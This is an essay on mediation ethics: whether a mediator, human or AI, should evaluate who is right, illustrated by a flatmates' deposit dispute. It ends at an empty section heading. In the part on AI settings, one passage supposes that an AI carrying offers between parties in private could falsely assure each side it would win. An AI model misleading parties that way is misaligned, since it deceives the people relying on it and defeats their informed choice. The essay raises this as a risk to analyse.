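# Should an AI mediating between two people ever evaluate who is right?

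## What mediators do, and three models of how they should do it

In mediation, a third person, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Neighbours, divorcing couples, companies, and employees in conflict with a manager all use it, sometimes because a court sends them or because a trial would cost more than the dispute is worth. Mediators have disagreed for decades about how far their help should go, and above all about whether they may tell the two sides (the "parties") who has the better case. AI systems now do some of this work, and the same disagreement applies to them.

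The United Nations treaty on mediated settlements, opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" on the parties. The European Union's *Directive 2008/52/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) adds that the parties attempt to settle "by themselves, on a voluntary basis". Neither definition forbids the mediator to voice an opinion. Telling someone "I think you would lose" imposes nothing, so the definitions alone don't settle whether a mediator should evaluate who is right. However, the directive does not cover bodies that issue a formal recommendation for resolving a dispute, even a non-binding one.

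Courts can order people into mediation, and some national laws require it, but any agreement is still voluntary. Under the directive, the parties run the process as they wish and may end it at any time. Jersey Law's *Petty Debts Mediation*, for example, describes a small court scheme on the island of Jersey in which the mediator may dismiss the claim of a party who fails to turn up, or give judgment against that party. But if both parties attend, the same mediator will not rule on the merits or express a view about who is right.

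Two principles, self-determination and impartiality, recur in mediators' codes. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution put self-determination first, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and a mediator who cannot remain impartial must withdraw.

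In an invented dispute, Ben left the flat he shared with Ana a month before the agreed date. Ana kept his €900 deposit, citing unpaid rent and a damaged table. Ben wants all of it back, and each of them feels wronged.

Ana and Ben could negotiate, which means talking it out with no third person present. They could go to arbitration, agreeing to let a private judge make a binding decision. Or Ben could sue, and a court would decide even if Ana objected. Mediation is closest to negotiation, but with a third person helping. The legal scholar Steffek points out in *Mediation* (2012) that court proceedings deal with legal claims, while mediation can consider every circumstance of a conflict, whether or not it is legally relevant. A judge can work out how much of the €900 Ana owes. In mediation, she and Ben can also agree on an apology, on Ben repairing the table himself, or just on an explanation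 of why he left early.

### A typical session

The mediator speaks first, and in a model opening statement from Oxford University Press teaching materials, she explains that she is not a judge, that the parties may leave at any time and that nothing binds them until they agree. She also warns that she may play devil's advocate and will "reality-check" their offers. Mediators use the related term *reality testing* for questions that make a party examine the weak points of their own case.

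Then each side tells its story. In workplace mediations at the US Department of Commerce, the person who brought the complaint goes first and says what remedy they want, and the manager follows. In the deposit dispute, Ben would start and Ana would answer. According to the legal publisher Nolo, neither side may interrupt the other at this stage, but they may respond to each other directly in the joint discussion that follows.

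After that the mediator may meet each party alone, in a private meeting called a *caucus*. The American Arbitration Association's *The Mediation Process* explains that a caucus lets people talk candidly when tempers are high and weigh offers without revealing their position to the other side. Ben might admit in caucus that he would take €600. The *Model Standards* forbid the mediator to convey that to Ana, "directly or indirectly", without his consent. The ban on indirect disclosure also limits the evaluations a mediator can give. If she relied on what Ben had confided to tell Ana that €600 seemed about right, she would be disclosing it indirectly.

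The parties then come back together, and the mediator looks for anything they agree on. They may repeat these steps or meet again on another day. If they settle, the mediator drafts the terms for both to approve, at least in the process the University of Strathclyde describes in *What Happens at a Mediation Session*. If they don't, the mediation ends and Ben can still go to court.

Many mediations depart from this order. *The Initial Mediation Session* (2021) discusses the decline of the joint opening session and cites a survey of 205 mediators at JAMS, a large private provider in the United States. A third of them thought the decline had done harm, 22% thought it had done good, and the rest saw neither. In the small claims service of the courts in England and Wales, the parties need never speak to each other, because a mediator telephones each of them separately, for up to an hour. According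 to *Mediation and Settlement of Small Claims Cases*, that mediator cannot decide who is right, advise on the claim or put a value on it, but might suggest solutions that neither party had considered.

### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

The vocabulary for this disagreement comes largely from Leonard Riskin, an American law professor. He sketched it in a short 1994 article and developed it in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996), which offered a grid for classifying mediators. He thought the field had no widely shared way to describe its practices, and he wanted people to know what they would get when they chose a mediator.

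Riskin's grid has two axes. One runs from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem. On the narrow definition, Ana and Ben disagree about how much of €900 she owes him. On the broad one, they also disagree about how flatmates should treat each other, and each may need something from the other that money can't provide. The other axis runs from a facilitative to an evaluative role for the mediator. Together, the axes give four types of mediator, but the types describe tendencies, and one person can move between them in an afternoon. Mediators still argue about where "facilitative" stops and "evaluative" begins.

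A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and helps the parties find their own terms. She doesn't judge the merits, make predictions or offer proposals. On the broad side of the grid, she helps the parties see the interests behind their positions. On the narrow side, she tries to make them realistic about a trial by asking questions, usually in caucus, about each side's legal position and what will happen if they don't settle.

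If Ben asks the mediator, "Am I right?", she responds with questions. She asks what he thinks a judge would make of the month he wasn't there, what he will do if the judge disagrees with him, and what he wants from Ana apart from the money. Ben may leave the caucus less sure of himself than when he went in, even though she hasn't given him her opinion.

An evaluative mediator also gives views on the merits, the likely court result or suitable terms. Riskin wrote that strategies at this end of the axis are meant "to direct some or all of the outcomes" (quoted by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney in *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*). A narrow evaluative mediator first studies the documents, then helps the parties see the strengths and weaknesses of their positions and how a trial would probably go. A broad one also predicts and recommends, but she bases her proposals on the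 parties' interests, so she relies heavily on her own understanding of those interests.

This mediator answers Ben. After reading the flat-share agreement and looking at photographs of the table, she might tell him that a court would probably let Ana keep something for the last month, but that Ana would struggle to charge him the price of a new table. She might also recommend a figure. Her answer covers his prospects in court but not whether he treated Ana badly, which was part of what he asked.

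Riskin found that mediators in the two styles make different assumptions about the parties. A mediator who evaluates assumes that they want and need guidance on the proper grounds for a settlement, and that she is qualified to give it. A mediator who facilitates assumes that they understand their own situation better than she does. Both assumptions can be true of the same person. Ben surely knows more than any mediator about life in that flat, but he may know nothing about the law on deposits.

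Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney report that many parties seek an evaluation in mediation, but add that some of them might do better with early neutral evaluation. In that separate process, an outsider gives both sides a non-binding assessment of the case.

### Transformative mediation

Robert A. Baruch Bush and Joseph P. Folger set out a third model in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994). They later recalled that one of their aims had been to alert the field to concerns about how mediation practice was developing (Bush and Folger 2014). They restated the theory in a revised edition in 2005 and reprinted the central chapter in *Transformative Mediation* (Bush and Folger 2010).

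According to Bush and Folger, evaluative mediators steer the parties towards outcomes that match their legal rights, and facilitative mediators work towards a settlement that meets everyone's needs. Bush and Folger think both approaches miss what hurts people most. They argue that conflict makes people feel weak, which leaves them confused, indecisive and no longer in control. It also makes them self-absorbed, and so suspicious and closed to the other person's point of view. Each state worsens the other. The weaker Ben feels, the more hostile he becomes towards Ana, and her reaction weakens him further, so their interaction keeps getting worse.

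The mediator supports movement in the opposite direction. *Empowerment* is the shift from weakness to strength, as a party becomes calmer, clearer and better able to decide. *Recognition* is the shift from self-absorption to some understanding of the other party. Empowerment usually comes first, because people rarely reach out to an opponent while they still feel vulnerable, and parties tend to relapse during both shifts. Settlement is secondary, and Bush and Folger expect that parties who regain clarity and openness will very probably find acceptable terms themselves if such terms exist.

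A transformative mediator therefore doesn't answer "Am I right?" either, but her reason differs from a facilitative mediator's. Bush and Folger want her to support each party's decisions while "never supplanting" them, and they warn that a mediator who tries to *get* a party to shift takes control away from that party. That seems to count against both opinions and pointed questions about the missing month. She might tell Ben she hears that he wants to know whether he was entitled to leave, and that it bothers him that Ana thinks he wasn't. Then she would ask what he wants to do about it. He could put the question to Ana, get legal advice or let it drop.

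To support their theory, Bush and Folger cite research in which people described conflict through metaphors, and almost all the negative ones expressed powerlessness or alienation from the other person. This is decent evidence about how conflict feels, but much weaker evidence that someone with €900 at stake cares more about the quality of the interaction than about the money. Bush and Folger concede that parties may not describe their wishes this way when they first arrive, and that explaining why people care so much about the interaction goes beyond research into "belief or ideology". The model has nonetheless had a serious trial in practice. The US Postal Service adopted it as the only approach in REDRESS, its programme for workplace disputes, and USPS's *Transformative mediation* lists the habits expected of mediators, such as staying with the parties' uncertainty and counting small steps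 as success. Unlike Ana and Ben, postal workers often have to go on working together, though Bush and Folger insist that the benefit does not depend on a continuing relationship.

They also believe that each model may be valid, but that a mediator can coherently practise only one at a time. At least one design for an AI mediator goes against this advice. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents in negotiations among several people, gives its agent a prompt that defines facilitative, evaluative and transformative mediation, plus a settlement-focused blend, and presents them all as skills. The facilitative entry describes a mediator who offers no solutions, while the evaluative entry describes one who predicts outcomes and points out weaknesses, so the two conflict when somebody asks who is right.

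### Where an AI meets a dispute

An AI system can encounter Ana and Ben's quarrel in three settings. In the first, all three share one conversation and read every message. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) used this setting for a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller, with either a human or a language model as mediator. Both kinds of mediator received the same written instructions and chose when to step in and what to say. They could also see how each party had divided 100 points among the issues by importance, including whether to apologise formally. Most human mediators know less than this at the outset, though the parties' priorities after the dispute matched their earlier ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order).

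In the second setting, the AI talks privately with each party and carries offers between them, much as the English telephone mediator does. The caucus rules on secrecy apply to everything it hears. Evaluation also becomes harder to check, because Ana can't read what the AI tells Ben about his chances, as she could in a shared chat. The AI could assure each of them that they would win, and keep doing so until their offers failed to meet.

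In the third setting, probably the most familiar, Ben alone describes the row to a chatbot and asks whether he is right. Only the first two settings are mediation. The legal definitions refer to a "third person", and neither the treaty nor the directive specifies whether software can count as one, but an AI in either of those settings does the mediator's job because it helps two parties who both take part. In the third, Ana has not agreed to anything, and she cannot correct Ben's account of the table or leave a process she doesn't know about. The chatbot's answer is advice to one side, based only on his account, and is closer to what he would get from a friend or a lawyer.

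## What it can mean to evaluate who is right

When Ben asks "Am I right?", he may want to know whether he remembers the messages correctly, whether he is legally in the right, how much of the €900 he can expect back, or whether he treated Ana badly. A mediator could answer any of these questions and decline the rest. People who argue about whether mediators should "evaluate" often have different questions in mind.

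Suppose Ben agreed to stay until the end of June but left at the end of May, after he and Ana had exchanged messages about it. A mediator could respond in at least seven ways.

| Kind of evaluation | What the mediator does | What she might say to Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | Compares an account with a record | "Ben, on 3 May you wrote that you'd be out by the 31st. Ana, you replied 'ok, thanks for telling me'." |
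| Explaining a rule | States a general rule without applying it to the case | "Someone who keeps a deposit to pay for damage usually has to show what the damage cost." |
| Reality testing | Asks about the weak points of a party's case | "Ben, if a judge asked where Ana agreed that you could skip June's rent, what would you show her?" |
| Listing strengths and weaknesses | Says which points help or hurt each side, without an overall result | "The agreement helps Ana on June's rent. She is weaker on the table, because she has no photo of it from before Ben moved in." |
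| Predicting a court result | Estimates what a court would decide | "I think a court would probably order Ana to return between €400 and €600." |
| Recommending terms | Proposes one particular settlement | "I suggest that Ana returns €500 and Ben repairs the table." |
| Giving a verdict on fault | States that one party behaved wrongly, or more wrongly than the other | "Ben, it was unfair to leave Ana with the whole rent." |

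These kinds of evaluation differ in what could show that the mediator is mistaken. Anyone with the phone can check the messages. Ana's "ok" proves that she knew Ben was leaving, but whether it also released him from June's rent is a matter of interpretation, and may be the whole dispute. Anyone can look up a rule, but the mediator has to choose which rule to explain, and the one about proving damage helps Ben, while one about notice would help Ana. Two competent lawyers might weigh the same strengths and weaknesses differently. Only a trial could test a prediction about what a court would decide, so if Ana and Ben settle because of the prediction, they will never find out whether it was correct. A recommendation can be more or less suitable, but not true or false. A verdict on fault depends on a moral standard that Ana, Ben and the mediator may not share.

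Reality testing fits awkwardly on the list because the mediator asks questions rather than giving her opinion. It belongs there because she asks about the points where she thinks Ben's case is weak, and he can usually tell that from her questions.

A mediator also can't deduce one kind of evaluation from another. Ben might lose in court over the rent and still have behaved decently, for instance if Ana's brother had moved in without warning. Similarly, predicting what a court would award isn't enough to determine what to recommend. Say the mediator gives Ben a 20% chance of recovering the full €900, a 50% chance of €500 and a 30% chance of €200. His expected recovery is 0.2 × 900 + 0.5 × 500 + 0.3 × 200, or €490. If a court case would cost each of them €80 that they couldn't get back, Ben can expect to come out with €410 and Ana can expect to be €570 poorer. Any payment between those two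 figures leaves both of them better off, on average, than a trial. To choose between €430 and €500, the mediator also needs some idea of what is fair, such as splitting the saved costs equally.

Software can run through this whole sequence. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of an experimental service called Claudius ADR describes a series of prompts that take a language model from a summary of the dispute to the possible trial outcomes, their probabilities, an expected value and finally a settlement figure. In twelve anonymised past disputes, once the developer had refined the prompts, the model's figure fell within 10% of the sum the parties had settled for. That is a striking result for a forecast of what two sides will agree to, but weaker support for the figure as a recommendation, because real settlements also reflect who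 could wait longer and who bargained harder. Parties who see only the final number can't tell whether they disagree with the probabilities, the arithmetic or the idea of fairness behind it.

### What the two labels leave unclear

"Facilitative" and "evaluative" each cover several of these acts, and experts disagree about which. In early 2025, the American legal scholar John Lande surveyed mediation experts about how they understood the two terms and how they thought other people did. His article *How AI Can Help Mediators Say What They Really Mean* documents significant confusion on both questions. In *Seriously, You're Really Still Saying "Facilitative" and "Evaluative" Mediation in 2025?* (2025), a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, he wrote that academics, mediators and lawyers all read the terms in "strikingly inconsistent ways".

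Lande recruited respondents through an open invitation on the same blog (listed under *All posts by John Lande*), so they were self-selected, and readers of a blog with frequent complaints about the field's jargon may be unusually alert to its problems. We can't tell from the survey how common the confusion is among mediators generally. But the respondents know the vocabulary well, and if they can't agree on it, Ana and Ben are unlikely to learn what their mediator will do from the word "facilitative" on a website.

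Mediators' practice often differs from the label they give it. *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, a study of small claims cases, cites Roselle Wissler's 2004 review of 27 civil mediation studies. The review found that in up to a third of cases, mediators who called their approach facilitative still assessed each side's case, suggested settlement options, predicted the outcome or put a value on the claim.

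Riskin popularised the terms but later criticised them in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). According to Lande's account in Mediation Magazine's *Using Real Practice Systems Theory to Understand Mediation Clearly*, one of Riskin's complaints was that people treated a continuum as two separate categories, although many mediators used techniques from both in a single case. Another was that the labels leave out timing. For example, neither term fits a mediator who moderates a discussion all afternoon and gives her opinion only as a last resort.

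Riskin first proposed renaming the axis, with "elicitive" at one end, for a mediator who draws decisions out of the parties, and "directive" at the other, for one who steers them. On this axis, a run of pointed questions may be much more directive than a tentative forecast that both parties asked for. He then moved from classifying mediators to a system of grids that plot how much influence each participant has over decisions about the substance of the dispute, the procedure, and how the participants will choose the procedure. For Ana and Ben, the grids would show who settled on the figure of €500 and who decided that they would discuss money first.

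The legal scholar Michael Moffitt traced part of the confusion to people defining mediation by what they think it ought to be, regardless of the kind of case. He wanted definitions that describe what mediators actually do with particular kinds of clients. Lande proposes a similar alternative in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a 2021 post on a Wolters Kluwer blog that lists possible mediator behaviours in plain terms. Mediators may ask questions and listen, help parties assess their interests and likely court outcomes, refer them to lawyers or other experts, or provide information. They may also make those assessments themselves, coach and advise, suggest or propose terms, predict what a court would do, or apply pressure.

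The menu lists helping Ben assess his chances separately from assessing them for him. Applying pressure is also a separate item, and a mediator can do it without voicing any opinion or give a frank opinion without doing it. The menu has no item for giving a verdict on fault. Lande says that mediators may add items, and a quarrel between flatmates seems to need this one, since part of what Ben wants to know is whether he behaved badly.

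Lande thinks AI tools may spread this plainer language faster than appeals to colleagues have, because it is "easier to train bots" than to change human habits. The old labels are risky in an AI mediator's instructions because experts read words like "facilitative" in conflicting ways. The instruction "Don't predict what a court would decide" is much harder to misread than "be facilitative."

### How the same assessment can vary

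If the mediator decides to say that Ana is entitled to June's rent, the effect on Ana and Ben still depends on how the mediator says it.

She may be applying the flat-share agreement, under which Ben pays until the end of June. She may be applying the law, in which case a court might also ask whether Ana tried to find someone for the empty room. Or she may mean that paying would be the decent thing to do, in which case Ben will want to talk about why he left. The three standards can give different answers. If she doesn't say which one she is using, Ben may take a narrow remark about the contract as a judgment that he is at fault.

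The effect of an evaluation also depends on who hears it. In a joint session Ana hears it too, and she may see no reason to keep bargaining once a neutral person has backed her. In a private caucus, Ben can take in bad news without losing face, but Ana can't correct anything the mediator has misunderstood. Telling both parties the same thing in separate caucuses avoids some of these problems.

It also matters who asked for the evaluation. If both parties want an opinion, the mediator is giving them what they asked for. If only Ben does, Ana gets a judgment she didn't request, and if neither does, the mediator has decided for herself that they need one. Lande puts what the parties ask for first on his list of factors that make an intervention appropriate or not.

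The list also includes timing. If the mediator forms a view after ten minutes, when only Ben has spoken, it may affect how she hears everything Ana says. Three hours later, with the talks stuck at €400 and €600, she has more information to support the same view, and the parties have already tried to settle without it. They may also find it harder to resist, because everyone is tired.

Finally, Lande mentions how confidently mediators state their opinions. "You'll lose on the rent" and "I think you'd more likely than not lose on the rent" could come from the same estimate. A mediator who says "€487" can also sound surer than one who says "about €500", even if both figures rest on the same guess about the judge. Lande adds that mediators also convey opinions through facial expression and tone of voice, which a written exchange would lack.

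### Hard cases

The seven kinds are easy to recognise when the mediator says them aloud, but much of what she does is less explicit. Suppose she sums up the dispute as "Ana had to cover June's rent on her own, and Ben feels he should have his money back." Every word may be accurate, yet she presents Ana's difficulty as a fact and Ben's claim as a feeling. This is at most an *implicit evaluation*, meaning that a party can reasonably infer her view from what she does although she never states it. It would be odd to call every clumsy summary an evaluation, but summaries that repeatedly favour the same party are hard to describe as anything else.

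Choosing which options to discuss can steer people further. In *Selective Facilitation*, Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) studied tape recordings of 45 sessions at a British divorce mediation service, covering 15 cases and three mediators. They analysed about thirteen minutes of one case almost line by line. The couple, whom they call Paul and Hazel, owned the family home and a second house that they rented out. Hazel wanted to stay in the home with the two children, while Paul wanted to sell both houses so that each could buy somewhere new.

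The mediator twice suggested that Hazel keep the home and Paul take the rented house. Whenever Paul came back to selling, she let the subject drop. When he worried aloud about the effect on his children if Hazel couldn't afford to run the house, she told him that he wasn't proposing to take their home away. She phrased this as a summary of Paul's position, which he was free to correct, but he could hardly do so without sounding like a bad father. She then offered to write up the parts of the plan that Hazel had accepted, and said she wouldn't suggest another meeting.

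Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. The mediator exerted pressure mainly by allowing discussion of one option and not the other, rather than by repeatedly giving her opinion of them. They distinguish this from agenda management, the routine work of opening and closing topics and keeping people to the point, which concerns the process and can be neutral about the result. The same words can serve either purpose. For example, offering to write a summary is normally routine agenda management, but this mediator offered to write one when Hazel had agreed to a plan and Paul had not.

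One transcript can't show how often this happens, though Greatbatch and Dingwall report that the mediators in their sample frequently worked with favoured and disfavoured outcomes in mind. They don't claim that Paul and Hazel would have reached a different result if the mediator had explored a sale. They also don't call the mediator's conduct unethical, since she was supporting the spouse people would normally regard as weaker.

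No mediator can raise every possible settlement with Ana and Ben, so leaving one out isn't enough to count as evaluation. A better test is whether each party's preferred option got a proper hearing. If Ben keeps asking for the full €900 and the mediator develops only partial refunds, he can tell what she thinks of his claim. Moffitt suggested another test in an exchange on Indisputably, where he wrote that he cared less about whether a facilitative mediator had suggested an option than about her reasons for suggesting it. That would separate a mediator who forgot an option from one who left it out on purpose, but Ben can't see her reasons, and the effect on him may be the same either way.

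Refusing to answer is the hardest case, because a refusal can avoid evaluation and still affect who gets what. For example, Ben may be about to turn down €500 because a chatbot told him that Ana lost all right to the deposit by keeping it for more than fourteen days. The mediator knows that no such rule exists where they live. If she says only "That's for you to decide", she has evaluated nothing, but Ben is still about to give up the money for a false reason. If she announced at the start that she doesn't discuss the law, and applies this to both parties, Ben can't infer anything about his case from her refusal. But if she corrected Ana half an hour earlier about the price of tables, Ben may assume that she would have corrected him too, and be misled by her silence.

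She could respond without telling Ben he would lose. She could explain the rule, or use an item from Lande's menu and send him to a lawyer. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes another approach, which some mediators use when people arrive saying "AI told me I would win my case". The mediator runs the scenario through an AI again with the party, changing the facts slightly and asking for the other side's view. She gives no opinion of her own, but she arranges for Ben to see a new prediction and helps choose which facts to change, so this is somewhere between reality testing and predicting a court result.

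### Can a mediator avoid evaluating altogether?

If summaries, questions and even silences can convey a view, perhaps every mediator evaluates and can only choose whether to do it openly. Lande writes that asking a particular question implies that the answer matters, and that a reality-testing question implies that the mediator finds someone's view unrealistic. If she puts more of these questions to Ben than to Ana, she is favouring Ana's side of the story. Wolters Kluwer's *What Mediators Do With Words* (2020) similarly says that each way a mediator can respond conveys something about what she regards as important. Coben, in *Mediation's dirty little secret*, goes much further and accuses mediators of routinely manipulating and deceiving parties to get settlements, whatever style they profess. His piece is an ethics column, so it's better read as an insider's accusation than as a measurement.

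Lande is surely right about questions. A mediator has to ask some, and she has to decide what is relevant to choose them. But that doesn't mean she must also predict, recommend or blame. If she asks Ben "What would you show a judge?", he can infer that proof matters and that he may not have any, but not that he would lose, that €500 is a fair figure, or that he treated Ana badly. A stated prediction also gives the parties something new to bargain with. Ana can tell Ben that even the mediator thinks he would lose, whereas she can't do much with a question. Mediators can evidently avoid these stronger kinds of evaluation. In the studies Wissler reviewed, those who called themselves facilitative did so in most cases.

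This reply shows that stated and implicit evaluation are different, but not that implicit evaluation is safer. Ben can dispute a stated prediction, ask for the reasons or take it to a lawyer. Paul had nothing so definite to dispute. If he had complained that the mediator was against selling, she could have answered that she had only summarised his position and mentioned some possibilities. Greatbatch and Dingwall accept in principle that a mediator may press for a particular kind of result, but they worry about pressure the parties can't see, or a goal the mediator has chosen privately and need not justify to anyone. By that standard, a mediator convinced that Ben's claim is hopeless might treat him better by telling him so than by asking him nine pointed questions.

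Greatbatch and Dingwall could find the pattern in Paul and Hazel's case because they had tapes. They distrusted participants' own reports of what had happened. A mediator that works in text can keep a full record of what it wrote. Someone with permission to read both caucuses could count the pointed questions put to Ben and to Ana, and check which options the mediator developed and which it did not pursue.

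## Self-determination: does an evaluation inform the parties or decide for them?

When a mediator tells Ben that a court would probably reject most of his claim, he can still turn down every offer Ana makes, so the mediator hasn't formally decided anything. But Ben has no lawyer and expected to win, and the mediator runs the meeting and knows far more law than he does. Her evaluation may leave him better able to decide, or he may just do what she seems to think he should.

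Lela Love, an American law professor who directed a mediation clinic in New York, fears the second outcome. Love (1997), in *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate*, holds that giving advice, making assessments and stating opinions don't fit the mediator's role, particularly when the mediator presses the parties to accept her view. A year earlier, Kovach and Love (1996), in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is an Oxymoron*, had made a similar case, and the transformative school largely agrees. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

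1. The point of mediation is that the parties decide for themselves.
2. A mediator's opinion carries so much weight that parties may follow it instead of deciding.
3. The opinion may be wrong, and little protects the parties if it is.
4. Once a mediator gives opinions, the parties try to win her over and stop working on the problem.
5. Parties who want an opinion can get one from somebody else.

So, they conclude, a mediator should not evaluate. (They also say that evaluation costs her her neutrality, which is a different complaint.)

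### What a free choice requires

Kovach and Love write that mediation assumes people can resolve their own disputes better than a judge would, and differently. Bush and Folger argue that making their own decisions and connecting with others matter to people as much as material needs do, and that people are just as capable of both. In an essay discussed on the Kluwer Mediation Blog in 2015, they argued that the courts had drawn mediators away from this principle and that mediators had come to enjoy the "high" of reaching agreements too much.

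Jeffrey Stempel, another American law professor, doesn't dispute that the parties should decide. *The Inevitability of the Eclectic* (Stempel, 2000) defends mediators who use both facilitative and evaluative techniques, depending on the case and what the parties want. He thinks that before people settle, they should normally have at least a rudimentary knowledge of what would happen if they didn't. He also complains that the strict view borders on tautology, because if mediation is defined as non-evaluative, any evaluation in it is improper by definition. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls evaluative mediation an oxymoron, but it doesn't answer most of the argument above, because an opinion could affect Ben in the ways claimed whatever the process is called.

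Both sides appeal to self-determination but interpret it differently. On one reading, Ben decides freely as long as nobody pressures him. Mamo (2024) objects that negative definitions like this one rely on positive assumptions about the people in the mediation. The definition works well if Ben knows the rules on deposits, understands his odds and can afford to walk away. If he knows none of this, being left alone doesn't help him much.

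On the other reading, Ben has to understand what he is choosing between. Doctors call this principle informed consent, and a patient's signature means little if the surgeon never explained the risks. Nolan-Haley (1999), in *Informed Consent in Mediation*, argues that mediators should follow it too, because a party who agrees without information has not really consented. The principle applies both to taking part in the mediation and to the final agreement, including whatever each party gives up in it. If Ben signs away €400 without knowing he had a claim to it, he hasn't chosen to give it up, even though nobody pressured him.

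According to Nolan-Haley, what the principle requires depends on where the mediation takes place, how voluntary the parties' consent is and whether they have lawyers. She expects her approach to make mediation fairer, especially for people without lawyers. That seems right, since lawyers have normally discussed their clients' prospects with them before the mediation starts.

Her argument shows that Ben needs information, but not that he needs a prediction from the mediator. Explaining the rule on deposits or sending him to a legal advice centre might be enough. Relying on the mediator's prediction is also a problem because the people who most need one are the least able to tell whether it is right.

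### How much an opinion weighs

Love worries about even modest opinions, such as a mediator saying that one neighbour should buy a carpet to muffle noise, or that a party has no standing to sue. In a passage Stempel quotes, Love writes that such opinions "carry enormous weight".

In *Evaluative Versus Facilitative Mediation*, Alfini (1997) published the transcript of a Florida panel where he put test cases to nine mediators and professors, including Love and Stempel. In one case, a landlord and a tenant without lawyers are fighting over rent, and the mediator tells them that she knows the judge, who is unsympathetic to landlords. Robert Moberly, who had chaired the subcommittee on Florida's standards for mediators, thought this verged on coercion.

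In another case, a retired judge mediating an injury claim tells a stubborn insurer that local juries almost always find the defendant liable. Lawrence Watson, a former trial lawyer who mediated large civil cases, saw nothing wrong with that, because he thought a tough insurance agent would hardly care what the mediator believed. He accepted giving an opinion if it was "just one little bit of data" that the parties weighed along with everything else. He wouldn't give one if he realised it would dictate the settlement figure.

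Love replied that a mediator never knows how much her words influence people. This objection is central because Watson's rule requires a mediator to know that. Donna Gebhart, who mediated appeals, took the cautious position that she wouldn't put a value on a case even if the parties asked her to.

Watson may also overrate how well professionals can resist an evaluation. *Using Evaluations in Mediation*, a page on a mediator's website, describes a "take it or leave it" effect. Once a respected outsider has said what the right result is, defendants find it very hard to offer more and claimants to accept less. Negotiators who fear that a client or supervisor will second-guess them are especially unwilling to do worse than the outsider's figure, and an insurance agent may well be one of them. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it suggests that having a lawyer or an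 employer involved can make an opinion harder to refuse as well as easier.

Stempel answered that a mediator also influences the outcome by staying silent. He told the panel that there was "a certain not-to-decide-is-to-decide issue". If one party is much richer or better informed, he argued, a mediator who doesn't intervene lets the more aggressive party win. He later wrote that the mere presence of a third person pushes people towards settling, because it makes the meeting feel a little like a court. If the mediator then refuses to criticize a bad proposal, the refusal makes it look legitimate.

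Love concedes part of this in her answer to another test case, in which a debtor and a creditor without lawyers are about to agree on an interest rate above the legal limit. She said that people shouldn't enter into agreements without proper information, and that she would tell these two she had concerns about whether their agreement was legal and advise them to get legal counsel. Raising those concerns is an evaluation of their terms, so she and Stempel disagree less about whether a mediator may ever evaluate than about how far a mediator may go before sending the parties to someone else.

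### Wrong opinions and outside opinions

Kovach and Love begin their article with a failed mediation. The general counsel of a large shipping company travelled from New York to Florida for compulsory mediation, hoping to settle a multi-million-dollar dispute with a union. In front of both sides, the mediator, a federal magistrate, warned that the company had no chance of winning on appeal. The union's representatives stopped making concessions, and the lawyer left in disgust. The company later won outright in court, after years of litigation and hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

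This is a good warning against giving a forecast in front of the side it favours. It gives less support to the charge that an evaluation takes the decision away from the parties, because the company's lawyer compared the magistrate's opinion with his own analysis and rejected it. Ben has no analysis of his own and might have given in if he had been in the same position.

Kovach and Love argue more broadly that mediators lack the ethical norms and legal standards that guide judges' and arbitrators' evaluations. Kathy Reuter, who ran a county mediation programme in Florida, gave the panel an example. A mediator tells a tenant that the judge always rules for landlords. The tenant goes to trial anyway, wins, and then points out that he might have listened to the mediator.

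Stempel takes the risk of bad legal assessments seriously and wants courts to monitor it. Stark (1997), in *Ethics Mediation Evaluation Some Troublesome Questions*, also defends evaluation only in certain forms of mediation, and only when the mediator does it competently. Love and Cooley (2005), in *The Intersection of Evaluation by Mediators and Informed Consent*, accept that a mediator's opinion can help as well as harm. They discuss what warnings she should give beforehand, how to obtain the parties' consent to hearing her opinion, and what standard of care she should meet in forming it. The warning matters because Ben can hardly weigh a forecast properly without knowing how the mediator arrived at it and how often such forecasts are wrong.

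Evaluation may also change how people talk. If Ben expects the mediator to announce who has the better case, he has more reason to argue about the messages from May than to ask Ana what would satisfy her. Kovach and Love think this recreates the adversarial climate that mediation is supposed to replace.

Stempel agrees that an assessment at the start can distort the talks, but he thinks it is much less of a problem later, when both sides are holding out for a ruling no judge would give. Javier Perez-Abreu, a family mediator on the panel, kept evaluation as a last resort for a single critical issue. Waiting only partly solves the problem, because parties who know from the start that an opinion will follow an impasse may spend the whole mediation trying to persuade the mediator.

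The remaining claim is that people can get an opinion elsewhere. Kovach and Love want mediators to encourage outside advice, and Love and Kovach (2000) apply the same thinking in *ADR*, their response to Stempel. They would call mediation with an added evaluation a "mixed process", so that people can knowingly choose it from several kinds of dispute resolution. On the panel, Love accepted such a process if the parties had picked the mediator for her ability to evaluate and specifically asked for her view. So Love mainly objects to evaluation the parties didn't request. Suggesting a separate evaluator is reasonable for a shipping company, but Ana and Ben might spend more on one than the amount they are arguing about.

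Florida has tried to write the line between informing the parties and deciding for them into its rules. In the 1990s the rules let a mediator "point out possible outcomes" but forbade her to give an opinion on how the court handling the case would resolve it. In 2000 the state changed the rules to make clear that a mediator who explains the law at the parties' request is not showing favouritism. Mediation Magazine's *Evaluative v. Facilitative Mediation Style* reports that many mediators certified in Florida still believe the rules forbid evaluation. According to the magazine, standards of conduct mostly ban coercion and tend not to ban evaluative techniques outright.

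### What lawyers want from a mediator

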